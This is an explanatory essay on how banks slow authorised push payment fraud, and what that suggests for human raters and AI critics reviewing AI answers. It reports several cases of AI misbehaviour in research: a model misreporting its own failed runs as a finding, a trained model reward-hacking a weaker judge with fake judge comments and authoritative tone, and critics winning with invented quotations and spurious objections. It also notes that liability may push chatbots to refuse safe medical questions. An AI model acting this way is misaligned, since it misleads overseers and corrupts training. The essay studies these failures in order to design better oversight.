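In authorised push payment fraud, victims send the money themselves, so the bank receives a genuine order from its customer. Evans and Patel (2024), in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, explain that a British bank could warn a customer about a suspected fraud but generally had to carry out the order anyway.

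Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) have allowed a bank to delay a sterling payment within the UK if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It can then question the customer or others until the end of the fourth business day. It normally has to tell the customer why it is holding the money and what it needs to know. It also covers any charges or interest that the delay causes, whether or not the payment goes ahead.

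Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, goes further. It lets the police order banks to restrict a person's account if the police believe that person is about to pay a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it. The law is meant for people whom nobody can persuade, such as the Exeter interviewee who kept paying his lottery agents despite repeated warnings and might not have changed his mind during a four-day delay.

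It is hard to tell from British fraud figures how well the holds work. Rules that make payment firms reimburse victims took effect in the same month as the holds, so either change could explain a fall in losses.

The British rules let a bank delay a payment only when it has grounds for suspicion and needs time to investigate. Both conditions would matter in AI review. A reviewer who waits five minutes before approving the wrong ibuprofen answer still doesn't know about the kidneys. An organisation could instead hold answers about medicines until the reviewer has looked up the drugs in an interaction database, and let routine meeting notes through without delay. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule.

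### Answering before the AI does

Researchers have tested other ways to slow people down. One is cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before accepting its answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer first.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for three-quarters of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others were assigned to one of three forcing designs, in which they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

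| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 49 to 8 percent, and forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. But forcing did not make people more accurate overall, which suggests that they also rejected more good suggestions. By a rough calculation from the table, accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off. Forcing therefore makes more sense where accepting a bad answer does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

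People rated the systems with forcing as more complex than those without it (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The people who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chose a design by user preference could pick the less safe one. With forcing, people who enjoy hard thinking made clearly more correct decisions when the AI was wrong, while the improvement among the rest was too small to be reliable.

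*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later, less encouraging study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports an experiment that is closer to a reviewer's work. In it, 214 people assessed the plans and drafts an AI had produced for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five. Before giving a final verdict, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step failed, and some had to do both. A control group just clicked a button to proceed.

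None of the prompts significantly reduced the share of errors that people accepted, compared with the control group. People who saw the prompt about assumptions had the highest raw accuracy, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, so it is unclear whether the prompt helped. It seemed to make people revise their first rating more often, but this difference disappeared after adjustment.

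These prompts came after people had read and rated the draft, and that timing may matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI. Wrong support did more harm when people saw it before judging for themselves than when they saw it afterwards. The prompts also asked about the plan behind the draft and gave no new information about whether its contents were right.

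Evidence on other ways to improve reliance is just as mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, in which interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, made reliance worse in five, and had no clear effect in six.

For raters, the most promising version is probably to write a short answer to the user's question before seeing the AI outputs. The ibuprofen rater would have to write "I don't know". It helps to realize this before reading a confident answer, because people in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments rarely admitted ignorance once an AI had given them an answer. Writing would also take time, and even a 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to a shift of 100 comparisons. These experiments tested people making decisions with an AI's help, not paid raters comparing two outputs, so the idea still needs to be tested with raters.

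### Checks that the author doesn't control

A rater who answers first may find that they don't know something, but they then need somewhere to look it up. When a caller says they are from the bank, the advice for avoiding fraud is to hang up and ring the number printed on the bank card, not one the caller provides. A scammer controls the story, the documents and perhaps the number on the phone's display, but not what is printed on the card. The romance scam victims Whitty studied asked for proof, but every boarding pass and official letter came from the scammer.

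British banks also compare the name a customer enters for a payee with the name on the receiving account, and tell the customer whether they match. This can expose a scammer who claims to be the tax office but uses a private person's account. The check helps less if the scammer never claimed to be an organisation, or has registered a company with a suitable name. A scammer can also invent a reason for the mismatch in advance and give it to the victim, who may then pay anyway.

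The same question of control applies to the evidence for an AI output.

| What the rater checks | Who chose it | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation in the answer | The model | The model, if the quotation is invented |
| The page that the answer cites | The model | Someone else |
| An interaction database that the rater opens | The rater | Someone else |

Opening the cited page exposes invented quotations and irrelevant sources, but a model can also cite a real page that is out of date or covers a different drug. The database is the most independent of the three because the answer did not influence what the rater found there.

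Running a program before scoring it is a similar check, but in Wen and colleagues' study, wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. Tests written by someone who knows the task but hasn't seen the program would be more independent.

A reviewer who reads only the final report can miss errors, as a recent case shows. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades them by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one task in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set their token budget too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone reading the write-up might well find this plausible, but someone who opened the failed runs could see that the models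 had run out of tokens.

Telling people to check is not enough. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to look up facts, but the raters still missed most of the errors. People seem to check when it takes little effort. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

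An organisation could therefore have the rating software open each cited page at the relevant passage and keep the scoring buttons inactive until the rater marks the sentence that supports the claim. This proposal is also untested. It would cover only claims that have a citation, and the model could still have left out the most important fact.

### When the same polish fools both reviewers

Many companies require one employee to set up a large payment and another to approve it. The second approval offers little protection if both employees rely on the same email forged in a director's name. Similarly, two reviewers of an AI output can both miss an error if they rely on the same misleading source.

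Suppose that two reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors, and that an error gets through only if both miss it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of this is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If they tend to miss the same errors, it is higher:

Chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers miss the same errors. If p is 0.3 and r is 0.5 because the same polish fools both reviewers, both miss the same 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5 percent, of errors. Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer misses 30. An independent colleague would catch 21 of those, but a colleague with the same weakness would catch only 10 or 11.

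A second reviewer also rejects some good work. If each reviewer rejects 16 percent of sound outputs and either can block one, two independent reviewers would block about 29 percent. If their decisions had a correlation of 0.5, they would block about 23 percent. The organisation would then pay for two reviews and block more good work than with one reviewer, but remove only about a third of the errors that the first reviewer missed.

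How much a second reviewer adds depends on why they make mistakes, as well as how often. If the first reviewer misses 30 percent of errors and the second misses 60 percent for unrelated reasons, 18 percent of errors get past both (0.3 × 0.6). That is slightly better than the result with a second reviewer who misses only 30 percent of errors but tends to miss the same ones as the first.

The second reviewer therefore needs different information from the first. For the ibuprofen question, the first reviewer could read the full answer, while the second received only the user's question and the two drug names, looked them up and listed what a safe answer must include. A third person or a program could then compare this list with the answer and find that the kidney warning was missing. The second reviewer would never see the answer's headings, confident tone or named guideline. Hiding the first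 reviewer's verdict would also help, since a colleague's approval is itself a cue to trust the answer.

The figures in this example are invented, and the correlation between real reviewers could be higher or lower than 0.5. An organisation could measure it by planting the same errors in the work both reviewers check and counting how often they miss the same ones. If the correlation is near zero, the organisation can add more reviewers, but if it is high, it should change what the reviewers see.

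The scam against Daniel ended because a second person had different information. The shop assistant had not heard the frightening call and saw only a man in a hurry to buy more gift cards.

### Scoring truth apart from style

A rater who gives one overall preference has to weigh truth against style, and developers cannot tell which one determined the choice. If raters scored the two separately, developers could train on each score for its own purpose. They could also count style only when comparing answers that have both passed a factual check.

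Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, tested a more detailed form of separate scoring with AI judges. They used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3:

Score = total weight of the criteria that the answer meets ÷ total weight of all criteria

A list like this protects only against faults that someone thought to include. In one of their examples, a user asks for an analysis of the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. When a model wrote the criteria from a single general viewpoint, the criteria rewarded covering all the companies in clear, professional language. Under those criteria, an answer with short profiles of firms such as Apple and Amazon could pass. When the model wrote criteria from five viewpoints, including those of a user, an expert and an educator, the criteria rewarded an answer that admitted the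 request was impractical.

In tests of how well AI judges' choices matched known preferences, the five viewpoints together scored 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points higher than the best alternative method. The experiments don't show whether human raters would improve too.

Human raters may struggle to keep the scores separate, since Hosking and colleagues' raters seem to have let an overall impression affect their judgments of fact. Developers could avoid this by having different people give the two scores, and by showing the fact-checker a plain list of claims instead of the original text. This too is untested, and whoever made the list could leave out or distort a claim.

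Raters also need a way to say that they cannot tell. Suppose 100 people compare a correct plain answer with a wrong polished one. Forty know the subject and choose correctly. The other 60 cannot tell which is correct, and two-thirds of them pick the polished answer. The correct answer wins by only 60 votes to 40. If half of the 60 choose "cannot tell", it wins by 50 to 20. If they all do, it wins by 40 to 0. The result is much clearer despite having fewer votes, and the developer could send pairs with many "cannot tell" votes to an expert.

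The option helps only if raters use it, so they may need to hear that choosing it is acceptable and will not reduce their pay or quality score.

### Adjusting rankings for length and formatting

Developers can also leave the votes unchanged and correct for style afterwards. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, publishes rankings corrected in this way. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in length and in the use of headings, lists and bold text, much as Miroyan and colleagues did for citations. The calculation estimates how strongly voters favour longer or more heavily formatted answers, then ranks the models as if their answers had been alike in length and formatting.

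The adjustment can remove a known preference for style, but it cannot add knowledge that the voters lacked. The imaginary raters described earlier gave correctness a weight of 1.0 and polish a weight of 0.6. Suppose these weights hold for errors that raters sometimes notice, but correctness has no influence on the vote when an error is too well hidden for anyone to notice. The table shows how often the correct plain answer would beat a wrong polished one in each case.

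| | Original votes | After removing the effect of polish |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that raters sometimes notice | 60% | 73% |
| Errors that nobody notices | 35% | 50% |

For the hidden errors, the adjustment turns a preference for the wrong answer into an even split. That is an improvement, but the votes still don't show which answer is right. More votes would only measure the split more precisely, so someone would have to look up the facts to find out which answer is right.

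The adjustment also treats polish as adding a fixed amount to an answer's score. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that an assertive tone may instead make errors harder to notice. If so, polish makes the raters' votes depend less on correctness, and subtracting a fixed amount cannot undo that. Some length is useful, so correcting for it could penalise an answer for including the warning about the kidneys.

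### Critiques written by AI models

An AI critic could point out errors that raters would otherwise miss. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained OpenAI models to find faults in summaries of short texts, and people who saw the models' critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. In summaries written to mislead, people who saw critiques also found the intended flaw about 50 percent more often.

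Larger models wrote more useful critiques, even though flaws in their own summaries were harder to find. But the models sometimes seemed to recognise a bad answer without being able to describe what was wrong with it.

People who had the model's help may also have searched less for themselves. For every 100 flaws that unaided people found, people with help found about 150, of which roughly 100 came from the model and 50 were their own. They may have found fewer on their own simply because the model had already named some flaws they would have found anyway. But if reviewers relied on the model to do the searching, its blind spots would matter more.

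More recent work uses the critic during training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces the human raters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the judge is weaker than the model it trains, as human raters may increasingly be. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes to earn a high reward instead of doing the task well.

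The researchers trained a Google Gemini model on difficult maths problems. In the debate version, the model wrote a solution and then, as a critic, argued that it was wrong. A smaller Gemini model read both and gave eight verdicts. If six of the eight favoured the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

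Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to use authoritative language and to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability is more important than the two extra points, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

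The model learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side than when it saw one at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This suggests that comparison alone is not a reliable check, although human raters may respond differently.

Kenton and colleagues also describe other recent studies with less positive results. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In an experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose during debate training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

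### When the critic is persuasive too

A rater who overtrusts a polished answer may also overtrust a polished critique. Kenton and colleagues' own results support this objection. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured wordy arguments. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. They think a critic will normally learn to exploit the judge unless something prevents it.

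Telling the critic to be honest made little difference. One version of its instructions said to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, but the critic was rewarded more for winning, so it learned to object anyway. When the researchers weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning short, the critic invented quotations and wrote in bold and capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solution's author reply made the weakened judge more reliable, even though the author adopted some of the same tactics.

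An AI critic may also be too lenient towards work like its own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on its work tasks, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a critic favors the same features in an answer as the model that wrote it, the two will tend to miss the same errors. A critic from a different developer might share fewer weaknesses, but this needs to be measured because models often learn from similar data.

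The objection is less serious when a critique is easier to check than the answer. A rater can take a minute to look up a claim like "Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of people who take lisinopril." But a rater who accepts "The discussion lacks clinical nuance" is trusting the critic's tone, because the critique contains nothing specific to look up. Saunders and colleagues' approach relies on people being able to judge a critique more easily than they can find the flaw themselves.

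A developer could require each critique to name a specific claim and a place to check it. The developer should also test the critic on answers already known to be sound, and record how often raters accept a false objection.

### Who pays for a missed error

Each of these checks takes time or money, and banks have more reason to use them when they bear the losses. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *HM Treasury publishes draft SI* (2024), a 2023 law required Britain's payments regulator to make firms reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud on the Faster Payments system. Under the rules that began in October 2024, the sending and receiving firms generally split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim. They can refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable.

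Reimbursement moves the cost of a scam from a victim who could do little to firms that can hold payments, check names and close scammers' accounts, though it doesn't make anyone better at recognising scams. Banks are allowed but not required to delay a payment, and they might rarely do so if they didn't have to reimburse victims. Some customers may take less care if they expect to get their money back, which is a reason for the gross negligence exception.

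Raters have little control over their own mistakes, because the developer or its contractor sets the timer, the pay, the instructions and the tools. Spending five extra minutes looking up a drug would have cost one of Hosking and colleagues' raters more than £1 in earnings, which is more than the fee for the whole pair. The developer and its users would have benefited from the check without paying for it.

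A developer that took over responsibility from raters would pay for the time checks take and treat a missed error first as a sign of a faulty process. If most raters choose the polished ibuprofen answer, for example, the developer should ask whether the raters had access to a pharmacist or a database before dismissing anyone. Raters could still be responsible for skipping a check they had the time and tools to do, much as a grossly negligent customer can lose the right to a refund.

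Reimbursement would be hard to copy. A fraud victim can point to a payment, a date and a sum, but nobody can trace a patient's kidney damage to one rater's preference among many thousands. A developer could be liable to the patient for the harmful answer, as Air Canada was to its customer, without anyone finding the rater. That liability would give the developer a reason to pay for better checks, but also to make its chatbot refuse medical questions it could have answered safely. No trial has compared raters' accuracy under different rules about who pays for their errors.
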